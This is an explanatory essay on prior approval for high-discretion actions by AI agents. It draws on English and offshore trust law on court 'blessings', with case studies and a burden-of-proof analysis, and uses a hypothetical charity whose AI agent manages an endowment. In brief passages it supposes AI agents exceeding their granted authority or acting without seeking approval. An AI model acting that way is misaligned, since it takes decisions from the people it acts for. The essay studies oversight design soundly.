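# Prior approval for high-discretion actions by AI agents

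## What does it mean to approve an agent's action in advance?

Prior approval, or pre-clearance, means that someone other than the actor permits an action before it takes place. Trustees who plan to sell a family company sometimes ask a judge for it, and a coding assistant asks for it when it checks with its user before deleting a folder. The legal practice is old and the software practice has existed for only a few years, but both address the same problem. One party has the power to act on another's affairs, and nobody could write down beforehand everything that party should do.

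### Delegation and discretion

In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Korinek and Balwit define delegation as one entity charging another with fulfilling its goals. Following economists, they call the entity that delegates the principal and the one that takes on the task the agent. The principal may be a person, a company or a charity. The agent may be an employee, a lawyer or an AI agent, meaning a software system that plans and carries out tasks for someone by browsing websites, moving money or running other programs. Principals delegate because the agent knows more, can do more or has more time. Korinek and Balwit point out that these advantages help only if the agent is free to use them, and that this freedom causes problems when the agent's aims differ from the principal's.

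Discretion is the freedom to choose among several permitted actions when no instruction settles the choice. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. Under American agency law, the law on people who act for others, the agent has implied authority to pick one, because implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Suppose the principal adds that the agent may spend up to $100 and that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. UPS costs $95 and the Postal Service $75. An agent who picks UPS because the Postal Service has been unreliable lately is probably within her authority, though she has spent $20 more than she had to. An agent who spends $150 is probably outside it, and would then owe the principal $50.

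Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a harder case, in which a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what it may sell and to whom, and whether it may hire other agents. A longer instruction would settle only some of these questions. Principals leave some gaps on purpose, because they chose the agent for its judgement, and others because nobody can list every contingency. Kolt adds that a human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes has a duty to ask the principal for clarification.

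The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that rules leave gaps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's published rules for its models to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case. OpenAI expects its agents to fill in missing details while limiting side effects and favouring reversible steps. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every case. It also says that clear rules make most sense where errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical. A rule that certain actions must wait for approval seems to fit that exception well.

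### When principles conflict or run out

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found a way to count how often a set of principles leaves a choice open. Their material is the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which an annotator (a person or another model) sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Take a list of principles, such as "be helpful" and "refer to experts". For each principle $c$, write $\mathrm{Pref}_c = 1$ if it favours answer A, $-1$ if it favours answer B, and $0$ if it favours neither. Every pair of answers then falls under exactly one of these headings:

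- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other. The principles settle the matter.
- Conflict: two principles point opposite ways, so that $\mathrm{Pref}_{c_1} \times \mathrm{Pref}_{c_2} = -1$. "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer, "See a doctor" the one that refers to experts.
- Indifference: $\mathrm{Pref}_c = 0$ for every principle.

Annotators exercise one kind of discretion when principles conflict and another under indifference, when no principle favors one option over another. In a conflict, the annotator has to rank one principle above another, and someone else can examine that ranking. Under indifference, the principles do not explain the choice at all.

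The team applied 21 principles to two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs of answers. Even where they agreed, human annotators picked the other answer 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in the Peking data. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also ranked the principles differently from the human annotators. On a scale from 0% (the same order of priority) to 100% (the reverse order), the models differed from the annotators by 35 to 53% on the Anthropic data and 16 to 25% on the Peking data.

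All of these numbers depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle, which itself takes some judgement, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. The numbers also concern annotators who compare finished answers, which is different from spending somebody's money, so the 15 to 20% should not be read as a rate for AI agents. The models are also old by now. The definition still applies well enough to agents, however, and redrafting the principles does not remove discretion there either. Adding principles reduces indifference but is likely to create new conflicts. Making them more specific reduces conflict but can leave more cases that no principle covers.

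An action is high-discretion when the agent's instructions and principles leave the choice open and that choice matters a great deal to someone who did not specify it, because the stakes are large or nobody can undo the result. Both conditions are necessary. A bank that moves £12 million on its client's exact order exercises no discretion, so the transfer does not qualify. Choosing a courier involves discretion, but it does not qualify either, because a poor choice costs only $20.

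### Why trustees

In a trust, one person or group, the trustee, holds property and must use it for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. For example, parents set up trusts for children too young to manage money. The trustee decides what to buy and sell, and often which beneficiary receives how much.

Trustees and agents are both established types of fiduciary, and their duties begin as soon as they take on the role. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes fiduciary obligation as the law and ethics of relationships in which one party exercises discretionary judgement over interests central to another's welfare, and the other cannot adequately protect themselves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) attributes the beneficiary's vulnerability to the fiduciary's expertise, which the beneficiary lacks.

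An AI agent with a broad mandate and a principal who is not watching is in a position close to a trustee's, although agency law looks like the more obvious model. The standard definition of agency makes the agent subject to the principal's control, so a client who dislikes what a broker is doing can telephone and countermand it. Beneficiaries usually cannot give a trustee such orders, and some of them may be small children or not yet born. The trustee has to decide for people who did not specify the decision and perhaps could not have. Trust law developed a procedure for approval in advance because a trustee in doubt, unlike an agent who can ask the principal, may have nobody to ask except a court. *From Bishops To Blessings*, an article on trustees' momentous decisions, treats the court's supervision as fundamental to the concept of a trust.

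The comparison has limits. Kolt notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the leading summary of American agency law, restricts the roles of principal and agent to individuals and bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations. By that test, software is not a legal agent, let alone a trustee. Lange accordingly places the fiduciary duties on the developer who controls how the system behaves. Trust law is therefore useful as a worked-out method for checking a powerful decision-maker, but it does not settle which person or company is responsible for the software.

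### Approval, standing authority and review

A principal can also control discretion by granting standing authority, which permits a whole class of actions in advance within stated limits, such as the $100 cap on the courier. The principal considers the type of action and leaves each instance to the agent. With prior approval, someone reviews the specific action, including who the buyer is, what the price is, and when the sale would happen.

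The two complement each other because standing authority always has limits. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf, scores agents on whether they take binding steps only within the authority granted to them and ask before exceeding it. The benchmark also records how often agents reach a deal, but does not use that figure to measure whether they did their duty, since an agent could exceed its authority in every deal it closes.

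Review after the fact lets an agent act first and holds it accountable later. Much of fiduciary law works this way. Kolt cites the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote that the fiduciary principle "replaces prior supervision with deterrence", much as the law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. Nobody has to spend time checking the harmless acts, which are the great majority, but deterrence relies on an agent that minds being punished. Riedl and Desai observe that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. A court could still make the developer or the operator pay, which gives them a reason to build and supervise the system with care, but the threat then affects the agent's behavior only indirectly, through them.

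Reviewing an action afterward is also useful only if there is a remedy. The principal who overpaid for a courier can recover the $50. But when a seller regrets parting with an unusual asset, a court can often award only money, and the software that made the decision has no money to pay.

Prior approval avoids both problems, but it has a drawback that Kolt mentions when discussing requests for clarification. Each request takes the principal's time, and enough of them defeat the purpose of delegating.

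### Required and protective approval

People use the word "approval" for two arrangements that come apart when nobody asks for it.

When approval is required, the agent may not act without it. If the user never answers a prompt asking for permission to send an email, for example, the agent does not send it. Most permission prompts in AI products work this way. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt discusses, asks for the user's consent before it acts, though its developers expected to keep this requirement only for selected actions as the project matured. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also covers user confirmations for an agent that works through a web browser.

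Protective approval is approval that the agent may seek but does not need. Trustees who apply to court usually have the power to act already, and they apply because they expect somebody to sue them. The law firm Stewarts' *Webinar recording examining Public Trustee v Cooper applications* says these applications, which are named after an English case, protect trustees from future allegations of breach of trust. Mourant's *Trustee decision making and the role of the court blessing applications* also treats approval as optional, saying that the trustee "may seek" it. In *Hughes and Others v Bourne and Others*, a 2012 High Court case, the trustees had settled on a course within their powers and could have gone ahead without applying. They wanted the court's "blessing", the term English and offshore courts use for approving a momentous decision that trustees have made but not yet carried out.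 The trustees made clear that they were not handing the decision over to the judge.

The difference affects which cases reach the approver. Trustees choose which decisions to bring to court, and because this takes trouble, they tend to bring only the few that frighten them. When approval is required, a rule written earlier determines which actions need it, so the approver may see a long run of dull requests with an important one somewhere among them. The purposes also differ, since a permission prompt is mainly meant to protect the user from the agent, while a court's blessing is mainly meant to protect the trustee from the beneficiaries.

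The procedure by which trustees ask a court to approve a decision in advance is awkward to carry over to software. A trustee goes to court because she fears for her own money and reputation. An AI agent has no money to lose, so it has no comparable reason to seek approval it doesn't need unless its designers build in a disposition to ask. Either someone has to make the optional procedure mandatory, or the humans behind the agent, who can lose money, have to do the asking. Required and optional approval can each occur in either setting, though. A trust deed can forbid certain sales without a named person's consent, and a company that runs an AI agent can seek an outside opinion only to protect itself from blame.

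### The endowment

A hypothetical scholarship charity in England has an endowment of £40 million and uses the income to support about 150 university students a year. Its largest holding is a stake in a private company, donated by the company's late founder. The charity's board of human trustees has put an AI agent in charge of the portfolio and told it to preserve the fund's value after inflation while producing enough income for the grants. A buyer offers £12 million for the stake, and the agent proposes to accept.

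The arrangement is plausible. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) analyses a similar chain, in which a client relies on a manager who relies on an AI system, and uses simulations to study how constraints and approval controls might work. Field trials have not yet been done. In the charity example, the agent's principal is the charity itself, acting through its board. The board holds the money for the charity's purposes, and the students' position is roughly that of beneficiaries of a family trust.

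The agent has standing authority to buy and sell listed shares and bonds up to £250,000 a trade, within the board's investment policy, and to pay grants that the board has awarded. It may also commission valuations, talk to buyers and draft contracts. It may not sign a contract to sell the founder's stake without approval, which its mandate requires for any sale above the limit.

The sale is a high-discretion action by any definition. The stake makes up 30% of the fund, so selling would spread the risk, but its dividends pay for a third of the grants. The founder left a non-binding letter expressing the hope that the charity would keep the shares. Private shares have no market price, so competent valuers could disagree about whether £12 million is a good offer. The buyer plans to merge the company into its own business, after which the charity could not buy the stake back.

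The agent needs approval before it can sign the sale. The board could give that approval. So could an independent overseer, such as an investment expert, or an automated system that checks proposals against the investment policy, if the board had authorized it to do so. The board itself doesn't need approval, because the trust deed lets it sell any investment. It might still ask the court to bless the sale, because the founder's daughter, who runs the company, thinks the price is too low and has hinted at a lawsuit. One sale can therefore involve required approval for the agent and protective approval for the board.

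Besides the daughter, an outvoted trustee might challenge the sale, as might the Attorney General, who has a role in protecting charities in England. A student might too, but will probably hear of the sale only when next year's grant is smaller.

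## How does a trustee obtain a court's approval before acting?

The charity's board in the endowment example has the power to sell the founder's stake, and it would go to court only because the founder's daughter may sue. English trustees have sought this kind of protection from the courts for about 350 years. In *Leech v Leech* (1675), trustees asked the Court of Chancery, which then dealt with trusts, "to guide and direct them" and to protect them while they carried out their duties, and the court agreed. Judge Matthews (2026) traces the procedure from that case to the present in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, a judgment on the family trusts of the Marquess of Bath.

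### From small questions to momentous ones

For a long time, trustees who wanted guidance had to start an administration action, a lawsuit that put the running of the whole trust before the court, and then halt it once they had their answer. Matthews points to Dickens's *Bleak House* to show how slow and expensive this was. In 1859 Lord St Leonards, a former Lord Chancellor, persuaded Parliament to allow a cheaper procedure. Under section 30 of the Law of Property Amendment Act, a trustee could put a written statement before a judge and ask for an "opinion, advice, or direction" about managing the trust property. A trustee who followed the answer was legally deemed to have done his duty, unless he had obtained it by fraud, wilful concealment or misrepresentation.

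Judges kept the new procedure for modest questions. One said in 1861 that it was meant to help trustees with "little matters of discretion". The judge assumed that the trustee's statement of the facts was correct and did not investigate it. If the statement turned out to be false or incomplete, the trustee lost his protection to that extent. Sometimes nobody appeared on the other side. In *Re Kershaw's Trusts* (1868), trustees asked whether they could advance £5,000 to a beneficiary's husband, who needed capital for a business and would otherwise have had to go abroad without his wife and children. The judge told them they could and should.

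Parliament repealed section 30, including its protection for trustees, in 1893 because new court rules had made the section obsolete. Judges still protected trustees who had told them everything relevant. English trustees now apply under Part 64 of the Civil Procedure Rules, while the Cayman Islands still have a statute much like the one of 1859. The main change is that a procedure Victorian judges reserved for little matters now deals mostly with decisions that trustees call momentous.

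### Four kinds of application

Mr Justice Robert Walker set out the modern classification in an unreported 1995 decision. Mr Justice Hart adopted it in December 1999 in *Public Trustee v Cooper*, which gave the categories their name. *Can Courts Bless a Trustee's Decision?*, an undated American article, gives the facts. A trustee held shares in a brewery for its past and present employees. The other shareholders wanted to sell to a larger brewery, and an investment adviser recommended that the trustee sell too, partly because the industry was consolidating. The current employees feared for their jobs and hinted that they might sue. The trustee decided to sell, but asked the court to approve the sale first. The charity's board would be in much the same position as this trustee.

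The classification covers four kinds of case:

- Questions of power: the trustees ask whether the trust deed or a statute allows them to do something at all. The judge interprets the document in open court, after hearing argument from both sides.
- Blessings: nobody seriously doubts that the trustees have the power, and they want approval for a momentous decision about using it, as in the brewery case.
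- Surrender of discretion: the trustees ask the court to make the decision for them, often because they cannot agree or have a conflict of interest.
- Hostile claims: the trustees have already acted, and someone says that they exceeded their powers or misused them. This is an ordinary lawsuit for breach of trust.

Hart warned that cases do not always divide so neatly, and one application can raise several of these issues. For example, if the endowment's trust deed forbade sales to competitors, the board would need a ruling on what "competitor" meant before it made sense to ask whether £12 million was a reasonable price.

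### Making the application

Trustees first have to judge whether a decision is momentous enough to take to court. Mourant's examples include selling a major asset, removing a beneficiary, paying for a beneficiary's spouse's divorce settlement and winding up the trust. According to *Lewin on Trusts*, the textbook that judges in this field cite most, a dispute among the beneficiaries may also make a decision momentous when the trustees should otherwise take it alone. The daughter's threat therefore strengthens the board's case for applying.

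The trustees then make the decision, subject to the court's approval. *Re A, B and C Trusts* (Segal, 2022), a Cayman Islands judgment, describes an application that went smoothly. A couple's family had three trusts there. The couple wanted the trustee to pay one of them a very large sum, which would leave about $650 million in the main trust. They also wanted it eventually to pass whatever remained in all three trusts to the family's philanthropic companies. The trustee consulted the adult beneficiaries, the companies and the protector, a person or firm whose consent the trust deed requires for certain decisions. It also took legal, accounting and tax advice. On 6 October 2022 it signed written resolutions recording its decision, and it dated its application to the court the same day.

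Next, a director of the trustee swore a long affidavit about the history of the trusts, the beneficiaries' likely needs, what each of them had said when consulted, and the matters the trustee had weighed. In England, the court's practice direction tells trustees that they must ensure "full disclosure of relevant matters" for the court's order to protect them properly. Sir Andrew Morritt said in *Tamlin v Edgar* (2011) that it is all the more important for the court to have all the relevant facts because the decision belongs to the trustees, not the court. The trustees must show that they properly considered whether the proposal would benefit the people it was meant for, and that they had no hidden purpose. Mourant adds that a trustee must disclose information that does not support its position.

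Few trustees would be so frank if opponents in other disputes could read the papers, so offshore courts usually hear blessing applications in private. *From Bishops To Blessings* describes a Jersey case, *In re M Trust*, in which beneficiaries asked for permission to hand over a trustee's court papers in an English divorce. The Jersey court reluctantly allowed them to hand over most of the papers if the English court insisted, but not the trustee's legal advice.

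Someone also has to represent the people who stand to lose, some of whom may be children or not yet born. In the Cayman case, the judge appointed a grandson of the couple to represent the adults and a senior barrister, Hector Robinson, to represent minors and the unborn.

Robinson reviewed the proposals, listed eleven considerations and concluded that the proposals would benefit the minor and unborn beneficiaries. The adult beneficiaries all agreed. The judge heard the case on 14 December and gave judgment six days later, about eleven weeks after the application. English trustees could once apply in simple cases without naming any defendant. Matthews thinks that after the Court of Appeal's decision in *Denaxe v Cooper*, trustees who want protection will always need to name at least one.

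### What the court asks

Once the judge is satisfied that the power exists, three questions remain. Hart set them out in *Public Trustee v Cooper*, and the Court of Appeal later approved them in more general terms:

1. Did the trustees in fact form the opinion that they should act in this way?
2. Could a reasonable body of trustees, properly instructed about the meaning of the relevant clause, have arrived at that opinion?
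3. Did any trustee's conflict of interest vitiate the opinion, meaning that it spoiled or might have spoiled the decision?

The court asks whether the trustees actually hold the opinion they have come to defend, because the law gives the choice to them. As Hart wrote, "first and foremost it is their opinion which counts". In the endowment example, the board may take advice from its AI agent, as it may from a valuer. But if the trustees merely forwarded the agent's recommendation to their lawyers, a judge might reasonably doubt that they had formed any opinion of their own.

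*Lewin on Trusts* divides reasonableness into process and outcome. The judge asks whether the trustees considered what was relevant and ignored what was not, and then whether a rational trustee could have reached the result. The decision does not have to be the best one. In the passage from *Lewin* that Segal quotes, the court does not refuse approval "merely because it would not itself have exercised the power in the way proposed". If valuers put the founder's stake at anything from £11 million to £14 million, one sensible board might take £12 million now and another might hold out for more. A judge who would have held out can still approve the sale at £12 million.

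One good reason for this restraint is that whoever set up the trust chose the trustees, not a judge, to make such decisions. Another is that judges may know less about the subject. In *In re F Charitable Trust*, Jersey's Royal Court said it would not normally claim more expertise than the trustee, and might well have less. It made an exception for decisions about whether to go to court, where it expected to form its own view, since judges know about litigation. *From Bishops To Blessings* calls it "curious" that the standard should depend on who knows more, and suggests the exception really comes from the court's control over legal costs. The Royal Court's explanation still has some appeal, because an approver who knows less than the decision-maker has little reason to substitute its own choice.

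The hearing is also poorly suited to finding the best answer. The parties usually do not exchange documents or cross-examine witnesses, and Matthews describes the procedure as less rigorous than a later trial for breach of trust. The procedure suits the limited question before the court, but it also makes judges cautious, because approval can prevent beneficiaries from complaining later. A judge who is still unsure whether the decision is proper will not approve it.

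*Cotton v Earl of Cardigan* (2014) limits that caution. The trustees of the Savernake Estate had bank debts to repay and wanted to sell Tottenham House, a grand listed building. Law Journals' *Cotton & anr v Earl of Cardigan & ors* reports that the house had stood empty since the 1990s and was decaying fast. Everyone agreed that the trustees should sell, but not on how. They had agreed a conditional contract at £11.25 million after a marketing process that New Law Journal's *Sale of land* (2014) calls limited. According to Estates Gazette, the Earl bitterly opposed the contract, while the trustees of a separate trust for his son supported it. The Court of Appeal upheld the approval. Lord Justice Vos said that the court was no rubber stamp, but that "caution cuts both ways", and that a judge with enough material should not refuse approval just in case a better offer turned up. On that reasoning,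 the founder's daughter would probably need more than the hope of a higher bid.

### When the court decides instead

If trustees surrender their discretion and the court accepts the surrender, the judge decides what the trust will do, instead of asking what a reasonable trustee could do. The applicants have to make a positive case for the course they want. For the endowment, the judge would decide whether the charity ought to sell at £12 million rather than whether a reasonable board could.

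Trustees usually surrender their discretion to the court because of deadlock or a conflict of interest, but sometimes they do so because the court is better placed to decide. In *Abacus v Hirschfield* (2001), a Jersey court had heard three days of evidence in a family dispute when the family reached a compromise that needed the trustee's cooperation. The trustee surrendered its discretion because only the court could judge how the litigation would have ended.

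In the Jersey case *Re Esteem Settlement*, a trustee left the court to decide whether to pay the whole of an $18 million trust fund towards a sheikh's debt. The sheikh had embezzled from his employer, which had won a judgment of about $687 million against him and wanted the money. The employer argued that payment would benefit the sheikh by reducing his debt and making him confront his dishonesty. The court found that the payment was too small against such a debt to do him any real good, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the supposed moral benefit did not count either.

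### The Longleat case

The Longleat application shows how a judge handles a contested blessing when the trustees disclose rather little. Lord Bath and his wife are the genetic parents of his two sons, John and Henry, but a surrogate mother in the United States gave birth to Henry. The trust deeds use words such as "son" and "issue" in their pre-1970 legal sense, which covers only legitimate descendants. It is doubtful whether that includes Henry, and no English court seems to have decided the point.

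The trustees had power to use capital "for the benefit of" Lord Bath. They proposed to use this power to change the trusts so that he could later add Henry, Henry's descendants and their spouses to the class of possible beneficiaries. They did not propose to add Henry yet, because that might have caused American tax problems.

Adding beneficiaries could leave less for everybody else, including John, who is still a child, and many distant or unborn relatives. It was difficult to find someone to argue their side. Henry's parents were poorly placed to argue against him, Lord Bath's elder sister was in an awkward position, and the next adult relatives were remote. The trustees put forward Caroline Miller, a solicitor with no stake in the trusts. Matthews was satisfied that she was qualified and independent, and in January 2026 he added her to the case to argue against the proposal.

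The full hearing took place in April. Matthews's second judgment in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (2026) deals first with the trustees' power. Miller's barrister, Alexander Learmonth, argued that the change would not benefit Lord Bath. Any money would go to Henry, probably after Lord Bath's death, and only if the trustees chose to pay it. He also argued that the trustees' purpose would be improper, because they were using a power meant for Lord Bath's benefit to help an outsider.

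Courts have accepted arguments like these before. In *X v A*, Hart refused to approve payments that would have let a wealthy woman give trust money to charity, because he could not see how they would improve her material situation. Matthews himself had refused in 2021 to approve a payment to a bankrupt man one day before his discharge, because it would have gone towards debts he was about to escape anyway. But he decided that the Longleat proposal had no improper purpose, because including Henry was itself a benefit to his father, Lord Bath. Lord Bath would have to spend less of his own money on Henry. He also felt a moral obligation to treat his sons alike, and equal treatment might prevent trouble between them as they grew up.

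The trustees gave little evidence of how they had reached their decision. One of the three had made a witness statement. Learmonth complained that this was "next-to-no evidence", with no minutes, correspondence or disclosure of legal advice, although the court's papers did contain at least one opinion from the trustees' barrister and some advice from an American lawyer. Matthews agreed that the evidence could have been fuller, but he did not need the underlying documents if he believed the statement and it told him enough. He did believe it, and nobody had asked to cross-examine the witness. Miller had not asked for more documents either.

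He found that the trustees had formed the opinion, that it was rational, and that they had no conflict of interest, since none was a family member or beneficiary. By "rational" he meant that they had acted in good faith, that their reasons connected logically with the evidence, and that the result was not perverse. He approved the proposal on 7 May 2026. Henry was not a party, so the judge left open whether he had been a beneficiary all along.

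The appointed opponent clearly improved the legal argument. She tested the facts much less, because her side asked for no further papers. That probably mattered little here, since it is easy to understand why a father wants to treat two sons alike. It is harder to tell whether £12 million is a fair price for a private company when the evidence is a statement that the trustees thought about it carefully.

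### How much deliberation must trustees prove?

A Guernsey court was much stricter in *AAA Children's Trust* (2014). The trustees wanted to have a valuable family property sold. The late father had called it the "finest jewel in the jewel box" and had left detailed but non-binding wishes that his children should keep it until they were at least 40. His widow, the children and one of the trust's two protectors opposed the sale.

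The court could not identify any meeting at which the trustees had made the decision they wanted it to bless. Law Journals reports that it found instead a "rolling decision" that had taken shape over a long period. The trustees had discussed it in telephone calls without keeping notes, and in many emails that they did not produce, although the other side's lawyers had asked repeatedly whether disclosure was complete. The court could not tell what valuation advice they had received, how they had weighed the father's wishes, or whether they had properly considered reducing the family's extravagant spending instead. It was surprised that professional administrators had not prepared a dossier and held a meeting. It declined to bless the sale, though it could not say that the decision was unreasonable.

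A year later, in the *Poon* case, the Jersey Court of Appeal had to decide whether proof of careful deliberation was a separate requirement. A trustee had decided to pay a beneficiary a large sum so that he could settle with his wife in their Hong Kong divorce, and then to exclude her from the trust. The wife argued that a trustee must prove in detail what steps it had taken and what it had considered. The court disagreed, because a trustee can reach an irrational decision after careful thought and a rational one after superficial thought.

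Birt (2018), in *Representation of Hawksford Jersey Limited re H Trust*, quotes a further passage that narrows the ruling. In it, the court said that trustees should still put all relevant considerations before the judge, with evidence, and explain their reasons. A short account may be enough if everyone knows the background, but the judge will want more detail when a decision is unexpected, or difficult and doubtful. On that view, the Longleat and Guernsey results are compatible, though a stricter judge might well have asked the Longleat trustees for their minutes.

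Guernsey lawyers now usually advise trustees to prepare a dossier, according to *From Bishops To Blessings*, while Jersey practice is less prescriptive. The endowment's AI agent could probably assemble one in minutes, including every valuation and message to the buyer. The dossier would help, but it would mostly document the agent's work, and the judge would still want to know what the board had considered.

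### A conflict nobody addressed

In the *H Trust* case, the trustee had made a clear decision but still failed to get the court's approval. The trust's only real asset was a company that owned a London property, bought in 1981 for £80,000. By 2016 buyers were offering between £1 million and £1.15 million. The property was deteriorating, the trust had no cash, and the trustee wanted to sell. The elder son agreed, but his brother and sister wanted to keep the property. They proposed a new trustee and a bank loan of up to £500,000 to buy him out and pay for renovation.

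The trust also owed the trustee £94,640 in fees and another £17,500 for trying to broker a family agreement. Selling was the obvious way for the trustee to get paid. The trustee had disclosed the debt, but did not acknowledge in its application or affidavit that the debt gave it a conflict of interest.

A court can still bless a decision when the trustee has a conflict of interest. Hart had suggested that a conflicted trustee could resign, surrender the decision to the court, or make the decision itself and apply to the court with the opposing interests properly represented. The *H Trust* trustee did the last of these, but did not show that it had noticed the conflict. The court wanted to see that the trustee had been aware of the conflict when it decided, and had considered why selling was nevertheless right for the beneficiaries. The trustee had also taken no tax advice, which it said the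 trust could not afford, and had not properly explored the younger siblings' plan. The court refused its blessing in September 2018. It later made the trustee bear half its own costs because the trustee had unreasonably failed to deal with the conflict.

The elder son wanted the sale but had opposed the application because he feared that the court's blessing would stop the family from suing over the trustee's years of delay. The court told him that it would be blessing only the decision to sell, and that the family could still complain that the trustee had sold too late.

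### After a refusal

A trustee can still act after a court refuses approval. The *H Trust* trustee could sell the property, but it would have no court order to protect it if a beneficiary sued over the sale. The same was true in Guernsey, where the court had not found the trustees' decision unreasonable.

Going ahead would be risky, because a beneficiary who sued could point to a published judgment listing what the trustee had neglected. A sensible trustee would more likely fix those failings by taking the tax advice and dealing openly with the conflict, and then perhaps apply again.

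The charity's board could likewise sell the founder's stake and authorise its AI agent to sign, even after a judge had declined to approve the decision.

### Petitions for instructions in the United States

American trustees have a less certain route. *Can Courts Bless a Trustee's Decision?* reports that, under the traditional rule in the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a trustee could ask for instructions only if there was reasonable doubt about the extent of its powers or duties. Courts would clarify an ambiguous trust deed but generally would not step in before a trustee exercised a discretion it clearly had. One court said judges "should not serve as legal advisers to trustees". An American trustee could therefore get help with what English lawyers would call a question of power, but could not necessarily get a court's blessing for a decision within its powers.

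Legislatures have since loosened the rule. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that 32 American jurisdictions had adopted in some form when the article appeared, allows court proceedings on any matter of trust administration, "including a request for instructions". Its drafters commented that no dispute is needed. Minnesota's version expressly mentions selling land, even where the trust deed forbids it, and California, which has not adopted the code, also lets trustees petition for instructions. But according to the article, there were few decisions interpreting these statutes, and it was still uncertain whether courts across the United States would approve a discretionary decision. If the scholarship charity were American, its board could probably get a judge to say whether the trust deed allowed the sale, but might not find one willing to say that selling for £12 million was reasonable.

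## Who must prove what, before and after the action?

If the charity's board asks a judge to approve the £12 million sale in advance, the board has to persuade the judge that its decision is proper. If it sells without asking and the Attorney General sues two years later, the Attorney General has to persuade the judge that the decision was improper. So if the same price, valuations and founder's letter left the judge unsure in both cases, the board would lose the first and win the second.

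The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. In an English civil case, the side with the burden usually has to show that its version of events is more likely than not.

### The applicant before, the challenger after

Trustees who ask for approval bear the burden of satisfying the court that a reasonable trustee could think their proposal beneficial. In the High Court's *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn* (2026), the first of the two Longleat judgments, Judge Matthews wondered whether trustees will soon have to show that the proposal actually is beneficial. He had heard no argument on the point and left it open.

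A beneficiary who sues after the event must prove that the trustees broke a duty and, if she wants compensation, that the breach caused a loss. She has better ways to get evidence than anyone at an approval hearing, since she can demand documents and cross-examine the trustees, but only after she has decided to sue. English trustees do not normally have to tell beneficiaries why they exercised a discretion, a rule that goes back to *Re Londonderry's Settlement*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1960s. She may therefore have to decide whether to sue knowing only that the trust sold something and that she is poorer.

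### A hundred proposals

A hypothetical example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed sales are improper, meaning that no reasonable trustee could decide to make them. The evidence clearly shows that 66 of the sales are proper and 4 are improper. The reviewer cannot tell from the evidence whether each of the other 30 is proper, but in fact 24 are and 6 are not.

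| Who bears the burden | Proper sales that stand | Proper sales stopped | Improper sales that stand | Improper sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 66 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenger | 90 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Moving the burden changes nothing in the 70 clear cases. In the other 30, putting it on the applicant stops every improper sale at the price of four proper sales for each improper one. Whether that is worth it depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let $H$ be the average harm when an improper sale goes ahead, and $D$ the average loss when a reviewer stops a proper one. The applicant should bear the burden if

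$$6H > 24D, \quad \text{that is, if } H > 4D.$$

More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the unclear proposals are improper, the applicant should bear the burden when $H/D > (1-p)/p$. Suppose an improper sale of the founder's stake would lose the charity £2 million for good ($H$), while a refusal would cost £100,000 in fees and delay before the board came back with better evidence ($D$). The ratio is 20, and the applicant should bear the burden. If a refusal would lose the buyer permanently, $D$ could be as large as $H$, which would change the answer.

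The table makes review after the event look better than it is because it assumes that somebody challenges every improper sale. A student who learns of a sale only when her grant shrinks can't be relied on to challenge it. If people challenge only half of the improper sales, two of the four clearly improper ones also stand, and the total rises from six to eight.

It also treats the number of unclear cases as fixed at 30, but that number depends partly on who loses when the evidence is unclear. Decision-makers have less reason to write anything down if they win on thin evidence. An applicant who loses on thin evidence has a reason to get another valuation and keep minutes. If this cut the unclear cases to 10, of which 2 were improper, putting the burden on applicants would stop 8 proper sales instead of 24.

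### When trustees must justify themselves afterwards

Trust law already moves the burden of proof to the trustee in several kinds of dispute after the trustee has acted, most strictly when the trustee has a personal interest. If a trustee buys trust property for himself, the self-dealing rule generally lets a beneficiary undo the purchase without giving the trustee a chance to prove it was fair. Lord Eldon's reason in *Ex parte James* (1803) was that no court could find out the truth in most such cases. The rule does not apply if the trust deed allows the purchase, the court approves it, or all the beneficiaries give their informed consent.

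The law is slightly less strict when a trustee buys a beneficiary's own interest in the trust. Under the fair-dealing rule, the purchase can stand if the trustee proves that he paid a fair price, told the beneficiary everything relevant and took no advantage of his position.

Both rules would apply to AI agents fairly easily. Suppose the company that runs the charity's agent also earns a commission from the buyer of the founder's stake. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the commission had influenced how the company set up the agent. It would make sense for the company either to get approval in advance or to prove afterwards that the sale was fair.

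Trustees must also keep accounts and produce them when a beneficiary asks. If the accounts show that £40,000 went to a surveyor and a beneficiary disputes the payment, the trustee has to justify it. If the beneficiary says the trustee received money that the accounts leave out, the beneficiary has to prove it. If a trustee has not kept proper records, the court may resolve doubts against him.

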